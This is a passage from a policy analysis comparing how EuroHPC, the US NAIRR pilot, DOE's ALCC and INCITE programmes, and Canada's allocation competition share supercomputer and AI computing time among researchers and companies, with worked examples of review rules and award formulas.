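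The 2025 winners included a study of emissions from sustainable aviation fuel, led by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The administration has since renamed the lab the National Laboratory of the Rockies, so the project was hardly a political favourite. However, if the 2025 round followed the same timetable as the next one, applications opened before Trump took office. The 2026 round would be a much better test, so it matters more that its list of winners is missing.

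Priorities can also shift without a change in a programme's rules. ALCC applicants need support from one of the department's offices, and the department recently reorganised them. Two of the six offices behind the Genesis call are new. One combines the old fossil energy office with geothermal energy, and the other aims to restore American "dominance" in mining and minerals. ALCC's guidance for 2026–27 still lists the old fossil energy office. When an office closes or changes its mission, researchers who depended on it may lose their sponsor.

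Budgets have a similar effect. In April the department removed one Genesis focus area because the offices responsible had no money for it. It also closed twelve others to Phase II applications for the year, and it plans to revise the topics for 2027. A team could pass its six-month test and then find no money left for its subject.

### Evidence that would settle the question

ALCC's reviewers score each proposal, and applicants can request an anonymised copy of their own reviews. The best evidence would come from the losing proposals. If the department published all the scores by field, without names, outsiders could compare the experts' ranking with the working group's choices. Merit review would be working if the group mostly followed the ranking, but the critics would be right if highly rated proposals in some fields kept losing to weaker ones in favoured fields.

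INCITE could also serve as a comparison for ALCC, since it awards time on Frontier and Aurora without a test of government priority. Both programmes publish lists of past winners, so researchers could measure how each field's share of the hours changed after the presidency changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025. If a field's share fell in ALCC but not in INCITE, government priorities would be the likely cause. A fall in both might have another cause, such as fewer applicants.

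The comparison would be imperfect. ALCC accepts only projects that already have funding, so a decline there might result from cuts to research grants. INCITE projects now need the department's approval too, which makes INCITE less independent of government than it was. Neither method would detect researchers who saw the list of priorities and never applied. Someone would have to survey them, or look for drops in applications from fields that a call had left out.

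For now, a team without a sponsor in the department can apply to INCITE for time on the same machines, which limits the harm that ALCC's priorities can do. Under a national cap, such teams would lose this option if an agency reserved the whole science share for government priorities. The agency would therefore have good reason to keep part of the share open to proposals from any field.

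## EuroHPC: several routes into a shared European pool

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, offers eight kinds of access to its supercomputers. It reserves expert review for larger requests, whereas INCITE and ALCC require it for even their smallest. A start-up can get 5,000 GPU-hours within two working days, while a physicist who wants 3 million node-hours may wait six months.

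### Matching the review to the request

Expert review takes scientists' time, so it makes most sense where a bad decision would waste a lot of computing. EuroHPC's smallest award for industrial AI is 5,000 GPU-hours and its largest is 2.4 million, so one mistake on the largest award can waste as much computing as 480 on the smallest. If EuroHPC gave the smallest award to 1,000 companies without judging their ideas, it would allocate 5 million GPU-hours, about as much as two of the largest awards.

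Waiting also does more harm to small projects. A team that only wants to know whether its program runs on a GPU could find out in a few days of testing, far less time than a four-month review would take.

Applicants can try to avoid expert review by keeping their requests below the threshold. A company that wanted 200,000 GPU-hours might get related firms to apply for 50,000 each. EuroHPC JU does not renew its small awards, which makes this harder. Under a cap, applicants would be more tempted to do this, and an agency would have to add up what each team and its partners had received by every route.

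### Joint ownership and divided time

Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU and host countries pay for the machines together, and each receives computing time in return. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a high-end machine, which EuroHPC JU owns. It pays up to 35 percent for a mid-range machine, which EuroHPC JU owns jointly with the host country.

The EU's share of computing time is proportional to its share of the cost, so it cannot exceed 50 percent of a high-end machine or 35 percent of a mid-range one. According to Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, the largest machines cost €567.8 million to buy, and the EU paid exactly half.

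The host country gets the rest of the time. Where several countries host a machine together, they agree on how to divide their time. Eleven countries share LUMI, a high-end machine in Finland, and Poland runs its own competitions for its part. *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers* (Maj and Ciżnicki, 2025) lists results that add up to 47 grants over eight rounds. It also reports that the national route involves less administrative delay than the European one.

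A Polish team that loses in the European competition can therefore apply again for time on the same machine and have different judges review its application. A government could copy this by dividing a science share between two bodies with separate panels, so that one panel's mistake would not shut a team out completely.

EuroHPC JU's governing board, made up of the European Commission, 36 participating countries and three private members, decides who may use the EU's share of time on the machines. Access is free for public-sector researchers and for small and medium-sized companies (SMEs) working on innovation. Commercial users pay market prices and cannot take more than 20 percent of the EU's time on any machine.

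Peer review is the guiding principle for free access, but the board can make different rules for projects it considers strategic, such as Destination Earth, the EU's effort to build a detailed digital model of the planet. In October 2026 the board endorsed giving Destination Earth time for 2027 and 2028, according to the list of board decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. The EU can also demand immediate access in an emergency, or for security and defence. Until this year the machines were supposed to focus on civilian uses, but *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) dropped that requirement.

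The board has also set limits by purpose. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), up to 30 percent of the EU's time can go to AI projects by companies and up to 25 percent to AI for science. On a machine where the EU holds half the time, those limits equal 15 percent and 12.5 percent of the machine's total time. At least 45 percent of the EU's time remains for everything else, mostly traditional scientific computing. A government with a compute quota would have to set similar percentages.

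### The scientific calls

EuroHPC JU has four calls for traditional computing. The figures in the table come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Call | Size of award (node-hours) | Basis of decision | Target time after cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200 to 2,500 | Technical review | 2 weeks |
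| Development | 800 to 4,500 | Technical review | 2 weeks |
| Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million | Technical and merit review | 4 months |
| Extreme scale | 100,000 to 3 million | Technical and merit review | 6 months |

EuroHPC gives benchmark awards for scaling tests and development awards for adapting software. Both calls have monthly cut-off dates. The awards serve the same purpose as discretionary time does for INCITE applicants, but newcomers know in advance how much time is on offer and when they will get a decision, and they do not depend on a centre director's judgement.

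The regular and extreme-scale calls are open to every field and have two cut-off dates a year. Experts grade each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan. According to *Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (Meštrović, 2023), a proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 out of 15 overall. A proposal with two 5s and a 2 for its plan would therefore fail despite its total of 12, and one with three 3s would fail because its total is only 9.

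A committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals, and a separate panel then awards hours in rank order until they run out. In Meštrović's example, a machine has 80 million core-hours to award (a core is one of the many processing units in a node), and three proposals pass. The top two request 20 million and 60 million and get it all, so the third gets nothing. INCITE's committee, by contrast, can trim awards to fit in more projects. Full awards protect the best projects from cuts that might ruin them, but they make small differences in rank matter much more.

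Universities, companies and public bodies apply on separate tracks. In 2023 EuroHPC JU reserved 75 percent of the time in these two calls for the scientific track, 20 percent for industry and 5 percent for public administration. INCITE does not divide its time this way.

EuroHPC JU seems to keep fairly close to its timetable. IT4Innovations gives 30 March 2026 as the spring deadline for regular access, and EuroHPC JU published the board's approval of the winners on 27 July, just within four months. The spring deadline for extreme-scale access was 4 May, or 27 April according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*. The approval for that call appeared on 17 November, a few weeks late, though the board may have decided earlier.

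### The AI Factory routes for companies

AI Factories combine supercomputers suited to AI with staff who help people use them. EuroHPC JU has chosen 19, and many still rely on older machines while they wait for new ones. Companies have three routes into them. All three are free for SMEs, including start-ups, while other companies can pay for commercial access, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

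The playground is for beginners. Each company gets access within two working days and has three months to use 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run two GPUs continuously. Staff check only that the project is technically feasible, and they take applications in the order they arrive.

Even this much computing is noticeable under some proposed caps. On A100 chips, which several EuroHPC machines use, 5,000 GPU-hours provide at most 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Barnett's example of a cap allowed each developer 10^21 FLOP a month, or 3 × 10^21 over three months. A program running at 40 percent of the chips' top speed would stay within that limit, but a very efficient one could exceed it. An agency could still approve small requests in two days, but it would have to consider the cap when setting their size.

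The fast lane is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. They can get 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours for up to three months, with approval within four working days. This route has no cut-off dates and no merit review.

Companies that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours use the large-scale route, which has two cut-off dates a month. An expert group judges how innovative each project is and what impact it might have, and successful companies get access within 10 working days of the cut-off. Maj and Ciżnicki report that a company must first have had a playground or benchmark award. This smaller award works as a trial, much like Phase I of the Genesis Mission, but companies wait days instead of months. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

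The largest award on this route is 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 274 GPUs for a year. That is roughly 620,000 node-hours, since EuroHPC's GPU nodes hold a little under four GPUs on average by Wood's figures. A physicist who wanted as much would have to wait four to six months. The depth of review therefore depends on the applicant as well as the amount requested.

### AI for science: review first, then order of arrival

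EuroHPC JU runs a separate call for scientists who use AI. It offers 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours for six months, and EuroHPC JU aims to give winners access within a month of each cut-off date. The call had five cut-off dates between February and October 2026, and the next is 11 December. It is open to university researchers with or without a grant, to public bodies, and to companies that take part in EU-funded research.

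All proposals go through technical review and expert review, on the same three criteria as the regular call. But awards then follow "a first-arrived-first-served order", according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). In effect, the hours go to the earliest submissions that the experts judge good enough.

To see the difference, suppose a machine has 100,000 node-hours to award, the pass mark is 10 out of 15, and every winner gets its full request. Four teams apply before the 30 October cut-off.

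| Team | Submitted | Score | Request (node-hours) | Award by rank | Award by order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 September | 11 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| B | 21 September | 8 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 October | 12 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| D | 29 October | 15 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

Team B fails under both rules. If the panel ranks the other three, D and C use up all the hours. If it goes by order of arrival, A and C use them up, and D gets none despite a perfect score because it applied seven weeks after A. With 160,000 node-hours available, all three would get time under either rule, so the choice of rule only matters when good proposals request more hours than are available.

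Choosing A over D is wasteful if a team with 15 points usually produces much better science than one with 11. The choice loses little if another panel might easily have reversed the two scores. Going by order of arrival also saves reviewers from ranking projects that have little in common, because they only need to agree on whether each proposal passes. That may be part of the reason they can finish in a month.

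Allocating time by order of arrival gives applicants no reason to exaggerate to beat a rival, but it also gives them little reason to improve a proposal that will pass anyway. Like Britain's one-week AIRR call, it favours teams that hear about a call early and can write quickly. The frequent cut-off dates reduce the harm, since team D could try again after six weeks, compared with about half a year after losing in the regular call.

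EuroHPC JU makes a large exception for research projects that already have EU funding, which pass without further evaluation and have priority. If such a project applied on 30 October, it would go ahead of all four teams in the example. This spares funded teams the risk, also seen in ALCC, of having a grant but no computing time. But the experts who awarded the grant may not have asked whether the project needed a supercomputer, and a team without a grant could lose its place to a project that no computing panel had compared with its own.

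An agency that allocated a yearly quota first come, first served would need to release the hours in portions, as EuroHPC JU does. Otherwise the teams that applied in January could take the whole quota.

### What EuroHPC has awarded

Between December 2021 and October 2025, EuroHPC JU awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to Wood. The average was about 62,000, but a small number of projects received most of the time. Figures from EuroHPC JU, apparently from November 2024, cover the three calls with merit review at that date:

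| Call | Projects | Node-hours awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 138,000 |
| AI and data-intensive applications | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |

Extreme-scale projects made up about a quarter of these awards but received 70 percent of the time, and their average award was close to INCITE's. Most of the 2,334 projects were probably small tests, since these three calls had supported only 289 projects a year earlier. Light review lets EuroHPC JU serve many people, while most of its hours still go to a few large projects that experts have compared.

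There is little evidence on how far requests exceed supply, and it is old. According to Meštrović's figures, applicants in the extreme-scale round of December 2022 requested about 3.3 billion core-hours, and EuroHPC JU offered 1.7 billion. That overall ratio of 1.9 is similar to INCITE's for 2026. Requests were about 2.5 times the supply on LUMI's GPU nodes and on Leonardo, an Italian machine, but only 1.3 times on LUMI's nodes without GPUs.

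EuroHPC JU awarded 759 million of the 827 million core-hours it offered on LUMI's CPU-only nodes, even though applicants requested more than a billion. Some proposals may have fallen below the pass mark, or the next one on the list may have needed more hours than were left. Under a yearly cap, an agency could put leftover hours into small awards that need only a technical check.

In the same round, 56 percent of the winning projects were in physics, from cosmology to fundamental particles, and 12 percent were in Earth and environmental science. These fields may have submitted more proposals, or better ones. Either way, if a government allocated its science share entirely by open competition, much of it might go to a few fields with long experience of supercomputers.

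Industry's actual share of the time is harder to establish because EuroHPC JU's overall totals do not separate companies from universities. The limits and reserves are therefore the best guide. One industrial award is public. *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) reports that four start-ups won €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo in a competition to promote large AI models. The compute award equals about 2 million node-hours, twice what the 25 projects in the scientific AI call had received by late 2024.

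### Buying time from AI gigafactories

EuroHPC JU is now preparing to buy computing time at AI gigafactories, which companies will run. These facilities will be large enough to develop and operate the biggest AI models. The EU expects each to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as its strongest AI Factories. The largest AI Factories should have about 25,000 processors each, so a gigafactory might have 75,000 to 100,000.

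The January 2026 regulation lets the EU either pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. The countries involved must at least match this, and a consortium led by industry covers the rest. Each public funder receives time in proportion to what it pays. If the EU paid the full 17 percent and the countries only matched it, the public side would have 34 percent of the time. On a gigafactory with 100,000 processors, that would be almost 300 million GPU-hours a year.

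The call for tenders of 30 July 2026 uses the second method. EuroHPC JU and several countries will jointly buy time from up to seven gigafactories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). These public buyers will serve as an "anchor customer", a large guaranteed buyer that reduces investors' risk. EuroHPC JU hopes this will attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Bids closed on 12 November. EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the gigafactories should start work within 18 months of being chosen. Most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

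The call announcement sets no percentage for science and describes start-ups and other growing companies as a particular focus. The regulation gives researchers some protection by requiring that part of the EU's time be reserved for EU-funded research, with priority in the queue, and by letting public bodies use the EU's time free of charge. The governing board must also step in if the division of time between types of user is badly out of line with demand, but it has yet to show what it would count as badly out of line.

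This is the EuroHPC arrangement closest to a public-science share of a national quota, because the public side would have a right to time on chips that someone else owns. Here money is enough to secure that time, but under a quota researchers would need both permission to use part of the country's computing and chips to run it on. If a government reserved 10 percent of a quota for science but bought only 5 percent of the available time, half of the science share would go unused.

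### Whether companies gain at the expense of science

A scientist waiting four months for a decision could reasonably resent a system that gives a start-up free computing time in two days. The largest industrial AI award is also about seven times the maximum researchers can get through the AI-for-science call.

If both AI limits were fully used, and the 2023 reserves still applied to the remaining 45 percent of the EU's time, industry would have 39 percent of the total, with 30 percent coming through the AI routes and 9 percent through the traditional calls. That is almost twice the 20 percent it could expect before the AI routes opened. Science would still have most of the time, about 59 percent, and public administration would have the rest. This estimate ignores strategic projects and small test awards, and it counts the scientific AI call entirely as science, although some companies take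 part in it.

Speed in itself is a weaker complaint, because the quick awards are small and can't be renewed, and scientists have quick routes too, for tests and for AI. The large-scale route is harder to defend. An expert group has two weeks to assess requests as big as some that take six months when scientists apply. EuroHPC JU could argue that a start-up's product may be out of date in six months, and that judging one kind of project is easier than comparing astronomy with chemistry. That explains part of the gap, but delay is the same problem for a scientist developing an AI model.

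EuroHPC's growth has also eased the conflict between companies and scientists over computing time. In October 2025 its machines had about 30,000 GPUs, with another 27,000 on the way. When capacity nearly doubles, companies can have a large part of it and scientists can still get more hours than before. Under a binding national cap, capacity could not keep growing this way, so free industrial access would be difficult to justify within a science share unless companies had to release results, as they do under ALCC.

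Another answer would be to give industry separate machines. The EU's rules allow supercomputers meant mainly for industry if private partners pay at least 65 percent of the purchase price. But in November 2026, EuroHPC JU announced that it had cancelled the tender for one such machine and approved a new one, so companies will keep sharing the general machines for some time.

The information needed to judge the complaint should already exist. Every year the computing centres must send the governing board an audit report and data on how the time was used, and the board must monitor the EU's share by country and type of user. If the board published those figures for each route, along with the number of good scientific proposals that received no time, outsiders could see whether industrial awards were growing on machines where scientists were being turned away.

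## The NAIRR pilot: broad access to AI computing for researchers and teachers

The NAIRR pilot in the United States is for people who have little computing of their own, whereas INCITE, ALCC and EuroHPC's larger calls give most of their hours to teams that already know how to use a supercomputer. Since January 2024 the pilot has offered researchers and teachers GPU time, cloud credits and the use of commercial AI models. Applicants usually submit a three-page proposal.

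### Why widen access first

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, according to a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). A researcher with so few GPUs would struggle to pass readiness tests like INCITE's, and the teams that do pass have better results to show in the next round. Allen and Taufer describe the same cycle in research grants, where universities with proposal-writing staff and good equipment win more money and spend it on more of both.

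An extra hour of computing also helps a researcher more when they have few hours to begin with. A researcher with four GPUs running all year has about 35,000 GPU-hours, so another 35,000 would double their computing time. The same number would add only 1.5 percent to EuroHPC's largest award for industrial AI.

Supporters of broad access also expect it to produce more varied research. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns against concentrating AI resources in a few companies. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a pilot project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and found a new security risk. Companies that sell such assistants have less reason to publish that kind of result.

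Broad access makes most sense for part of the compute supply, because the argument for it is weaker for research that only works at a large scale, such as INCITE's medical model for veterans.

### A pool of federal machines and donated resources

A government task force began planning NAIRR in 2020. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. That was too little time to build a supercomputer, so the pilot combined machines that federal agencies already supported with what companies donated. NSF started with 10 other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. By September 2025 the pilot had 14 agencies and 28 outside partners, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had backed a permanent version.

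Most of the federal machines are at university computing centres. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five with Nvidia's H100 or related Grace Hopper chips, 1,360 chips in all. The pilot gets only part of their time, because other researchers use them too, some through NSF's general ACCESS programme.

Companies provide more varied resources. Microsoft and IBM offer cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic offer the use of their models, and others give software or time on unusual AI chips. The cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year. Antypas's *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) reports that 266 projects had federal resources and 172 had company resources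 by the end of March 2025, with some projects counted in both groups.

### What applicants can ask for

The pilot has four application routes. The start-up route is for projects that are just starting, not for start-up companies.

| Route | Purpose | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Tests on one resource for up to three months | Online form, optional one-page document | Within two weeks |
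| Research | Projects of up to 12 months | Three-page proposal | Within three months |
| Classroom | Courses and short training | Three-page proposal | Similar to research |
| Deep partnership | Research done jointly with a company | Similar to research | Varies by company |

People who only want to try out AI tools can use a sandbox, which is an isolated workspace. NAIRR Pilot's *Welcome to Nairr Sandbox Workspaces* describes sandboxes as open to anyone interested in an allocation.

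Research projects must involve AI, take place in the United States and make their results open. The pilot gives priority to work in its focus areas, such as AI for scientific discovery or making AI easier to interpret and trust. As with ALCC, a team needs money from elsewhere for the research itself, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This requirement excludes some of the people with the fewest resources, although a professor whose university already pays a salary and supports students may need little else.

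About one page of the three-page proposal explains the scientific goal, and another calculates how much computing the project needs. The rest describes the team and the technical help it needs. Many proposals are rejected because of the computing calculation. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) compares good and bad examples. In a bad one, a team requests 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team mentions earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but never says how many new ones it will run.

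In one good example of a request, the team starts from a measurement. Its last training run took about 500 hours on an A100 chip, and it plans 200 runs to compare models and settings. It would split the work between GPUs and specialised Intel chips, so it asks for 50,000 hours on the GPUs and 25,000 on the Intel chips. A reviewer can check each step and see what work would be cut if the award were smaller.

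Another team wants to add a chatbot to a website with a million monthly users. It asks for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens, based on 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. Michael and Middelkoop call this request excellent too, though those figures come to $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year. Requests like this would be awkward under a quota measured in FLOP, because an agency would have to convert dollars into operations and rely on the company to say how many operations its model uses per token.

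Teaching needs much less. In a sample request for a class of 150 students, ordinary coursework runs on CPUs alone, and each student gets 20 hours on part of a GPU for a final project, for a total of 3,000 GPU-hours. Voltage Park's donation would cover more than 300 such classes.

### Monthly review and matching

Researchers can apply at any time, and proposals that arrive by the 15th of the month usually go into that month's review. At least two people review each proposal, and larger or more complex requests may get more reviewers. They consider whether the team has relevant experience and whether the project fits the focus areas, is feasible and ready to start, and needs the pilot's resources.

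Applicants must show that their method has scientific merit or that experts have already reviewed it. A team with a merit-reviewed grant can cite the earlier review, so the reviewers don't have to judge the science in full again. This mainly helps teams that have already won grants, because the others must make the scientific case in the same three pages.

After review, a committee with a representative from every organisation that provides resources matches the successful projects to those resources. It can move a project to another machine or change the amount it receives, for example if the machine the team chose is full. The committee has to place each project among dozens of different offers, whereas INCITE's committee divides time on two machines. A science share spread across universities and cloud companies would need a similar committee.

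The process seems to have slowed as the pilot grew. In 2024 the pilot said it usually decided on proposals by the end of the month after the deadline. By January 2026 it promised an answer within three months, plus one to three weeks to get access. That is still faster than INCITE, and a rejected team can try again the next month instead of the next year. The call is always open, which helps applicants with heavy teaching loads. Allen and Taufer worry that short deadlines, such as the roughly six weeks for the first Genesis Mission awards, favour universities that already have partners and administrators.

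### From 35 projects to more than 800

NSF and the Energy Department announced the pilot's first 35 projects in May 2024. Twenty-seven used NSF-funded systems and eight used the department's, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The pilot has grown quickly since then.

| Date | Projects or teams supported | States |
|---|---|---|
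| May 2024 | 35 | not given |
| April 2025 | 350 | 42 |
| Mid-2025 | more than 400 | 48 |
| Early 2026 | more than 600 | 50 |
| September 2026 | more than 800 | 50 |

The counts don't all cover the same thing. For example, the mid-2025 figure includes educators, while NSF's latest figure is for research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the total at about 900 research teams and educators. At least 6,000 students had also used the pilot by early 2026.

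Demand was high from the start, with more than 150 requests in the first open call (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*). A year later the pilot had received more than 600 and approved 350. That suggests a success rate of up to 58 percent, close to INCITE's 53 percent, but some requests may still have been waiting for a decision. NSF does not appear to have published an official rate or an average award size. The pilot's website lists every award with the resources it received, so outsiders could work out the sizes.

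It is harder to tell whether the pilot has reached the people it is for. Even with a project in all 50 states, most of the hours could be going to a few rich universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the top tier of research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national academic resources between 2014 and 2023. Those figures end just before the pilot began, so they show the problem it inherited. The same breakdown of the pilot's own hours would show whom it reaches far better than a count of states does.

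One result suggests that small awards can be enough for good work. A Cornell University team used a start-up allocation to build KnotGym, a simulated world in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and presented the work at one of the main AI conferences. The systems managed simple knots but did worse as the knots got more complex.

### The Operations Center

In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent NAIRR Operations Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego centre, also directs the new one. The Texas Advanced Computing Center is the partner, and Maytal Dahan, who already works on the pilot's website, will represent the Texas centre on the leadership team.

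The money, about $7 million a year, pays for people and software. Under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the Center may not use it to buy or run the machines that researchers compute on, or to hold competitions to choose which machines join the pool. The Center's first job is to replace the pilot's website within 12 months, and by then it must also submit a plan for handling allocations and user support. It has 24 months to complete the transfer, and the plan may keep some of the pilot's teams. If the schedule holds, researchers will probably apply under much the same system until at least late 2027.

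The two host institutions have an interest in the outcome because both run machines in the pool. If the Center takes over allocation, its staff could help match projects to their own employers' computers. NSF's ban on competitions for new resources removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the matching committee will also need to guard against conflicts. An agency running a science share would probably hire a computing centre to do this work, since few other organisations know how, and would then face the same problem.

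Reports of a larger expansion concern a separate programme. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reported that NSF would begin by supporting 10 regional hubs. NSF confirms that the hubs will expand access to computing through partnerships that include state and local governments, and that the Operations Center will coordinate with them. If split equally, the $100 million would give each hub $10 million. But the money is for the regions, and NSF promised no new chips for the national pool when it announced the Operations Center. As of June 2025, Congress had not fully authorised or funded NAIRR, according to *Now More Than Ever*. The pool's size still depends largely on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

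### Whether donations strengthen the donors

Companies that donate to the pilot also benefit from it. Students who learn on one company's cloud may go on paying for it after the free credits run out, and research built on a closed model can continue only while the company keeps the model available. Critics argue that the programme will bring new customers to a few companies, although it is meant to make researchers less dependent on them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made an early version of this criticism when NAIRR was still a plan.

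Donors can also stop giving. By September 2025 the pilot listed the clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and they still were in January 2026. In December 2024, NSF had given the San Diego centre a grant to support researchers on Nvidia's cloud (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*). Public money had therefore gone into supporting a free resource that new applicants later couldn't count on getting.

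Donors might also influence which research happens. Company representatives sit on the matching committee, where they could see a proposal to look for faults in their own products. The pilot lets applicants who want only federal resources hide their proposals from companies. This protects researchers who can do the work on a university machine, but not those who need free tokens from a company to test its commercial model. Donors have more say in deep partnerships because the subjects on offer differ from company to company.

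Antypas, who directs the NSF office that oversees advanced computing, said in 2025 that the partnership offers a much richer set of resources than a public programme could alone. Some of these resources, such as the newest commercial models, are ones a government could not build itself. Federal officials, not donors, set the policy on allocations, according to NAIRR Pilot. Because several competing companies contribute, no single one can easily dictate terms.

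This is a good argument for accepting donations but a poor one for relying on them. There is no clear evidence that donors have steered the research, but the paused cloud resources show that the supply is uncertain. A compute cap would make it less certain, because companies could not replace the hours they donated and would probably donate fewer. A share fixed by law would not depend on companies' generosity. The government would still have to decide whether donated hours came out of the science share or the company's own part of the quota. Only the latter would increase the computing available for science.

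### Whether the awards are too small for large models

The other common criticism is that the pilot keeps academics busy with small models while companies build the ones that matter. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's machines had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s, when Meta planned to have bought more than 350,000 by the end of the year. Most of the pilot's machines were also used for other work. CSET estimated that projects were allocated 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which would have let a single team train a model like GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

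These figures are now out of date. The Summit supercomputer, which provided 87.5 percent of that capacity, was due to close in October 2024. The pilot has since gained newer machines, and Voltage Park's million H100-hours alone could provide up to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as everything CSET counted. But companies' use of computing has grown much faster. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, it would increase 50-fold between CSET's estimate and December 2026.

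The sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours falls far short of what such training needs. On A100s, it would provide at most 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of CSET's total. The pilot said in 2024 that it set no upper limit on requests, but the matching committee can allocate only the resources it has.

But much AI research doesn't require training a large model. A team can study an existing model's security, adapt it to recognise crop pests or test it on knots. Researchers can also share the hardware needed to work on a large model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project that uses the pilot's resources, will let scientists examine and alter the inner workings of models with a trillion parameters. They can run their experiments through a shared service, so each team doesn't need enough GPUs to hold the model.

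Sharing does not help with questions about training itself, such as how a model acquires a dangerous ability as it grows. Answering those questions requires a training run, and no project would get enough hours for one if the hours were divided among 800 projects. Antypas suggested that the largest work may need consortia, in which many researchers apply together for one very large allocation. INCITE already supports something close to this with AuroraGPT. A science share could do the same by keeping most awards small and reserving enough hours for one or two joint training runs a year. The resulting models would be open to everyone who missed out on computing time because of those runs.

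## Sharing by formula, lottery or tradable permit

A researcher with a good idea but no grant or experience of large machines would do badly in several of the competitions described so far. INCITE expects applicants to provide scaling tests, ALCC expects them to have funding from elsewhere, and even good proposals fail when the hours run out. Other ways of sharing computing time depend less on judging which proposals are best. Canada gives most applicants part of what they request, and the American ACCESS programme gives out small amounts with very little review. Some research funders use lotteries, and two recent proposals would let companies trade compute permits.

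### Canada's partial awards

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada coordinates national computing systems for more than 20,000 researchers. Anyone with an active account can run jobs on spare capacity without writing a proposal. Groups that need more enter the yearly Resource Allocation Competition. The minimum request is 200 core-years (one processor core running for a year is one core-year) or 25 "reference GPU units" for a year. Twenty-five units equal about six Nvidia A100 chips or two H100s.

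More than 100 experts from Canadian universities volunteer to score the applications out of 5, and technical staff check the amounts requested. Most panels then set a cutoff for receiving time, but the Alliance sets its cutoff very low. In the 2025 round, every request for CPU time that scored at least 2.1 received some, and the average score was 3.9. One of the competition's stated principles is that all applicants share the effects of a shortage.

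The 2025 round attracted 702 applications. The Alliance met most of the demand for ordinary processors but less than a third of the demand for GPUs.

| 2025 round | Capacity | Requested | Awarded | Share of requests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (core-years) | 700,192 | 491,353 | 416,260 | 84% |
| GPU (reference unit-years) | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% |

New machines had roughly tripled the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's CPU and GPU capacity in a year. Requests for CPUs rose by only a tenth, so the share the Alliance could meet jumped from 43 to 84 percent. Requests for GPUs nearly doubled, and the share it could meet rose only from 21 to 31 percent. The Alliance had met between 15 and 39 percent of GPU requests in every round from 2016 to 2024, according to its *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*. A government that tripled its science share would probably still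 have to turn down many requests from AI researchers.

### How the formula works

For CPU time, a formula sets each award from the application's score and the size of the request. *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) explains the version for the 2021 round, when computing was scarcer and applications needed a score of 3.0. The Alliance made much smaller cuts in 2025.

The formula first scales each request by the application's rank, so an application that scored higher than 85 percent of the others keeps 85 percent of its request. A second step cuts large requests in brackets, like an income tax. The first 100 core-years lose nothing, the part between 100 and 1,000 loses 24 percent, and the part above 1,000 loses 38 percent. Small projects also had a guaranteed minimum, and the published results suggest that the Alliance added a bonus for small requests with low scores.

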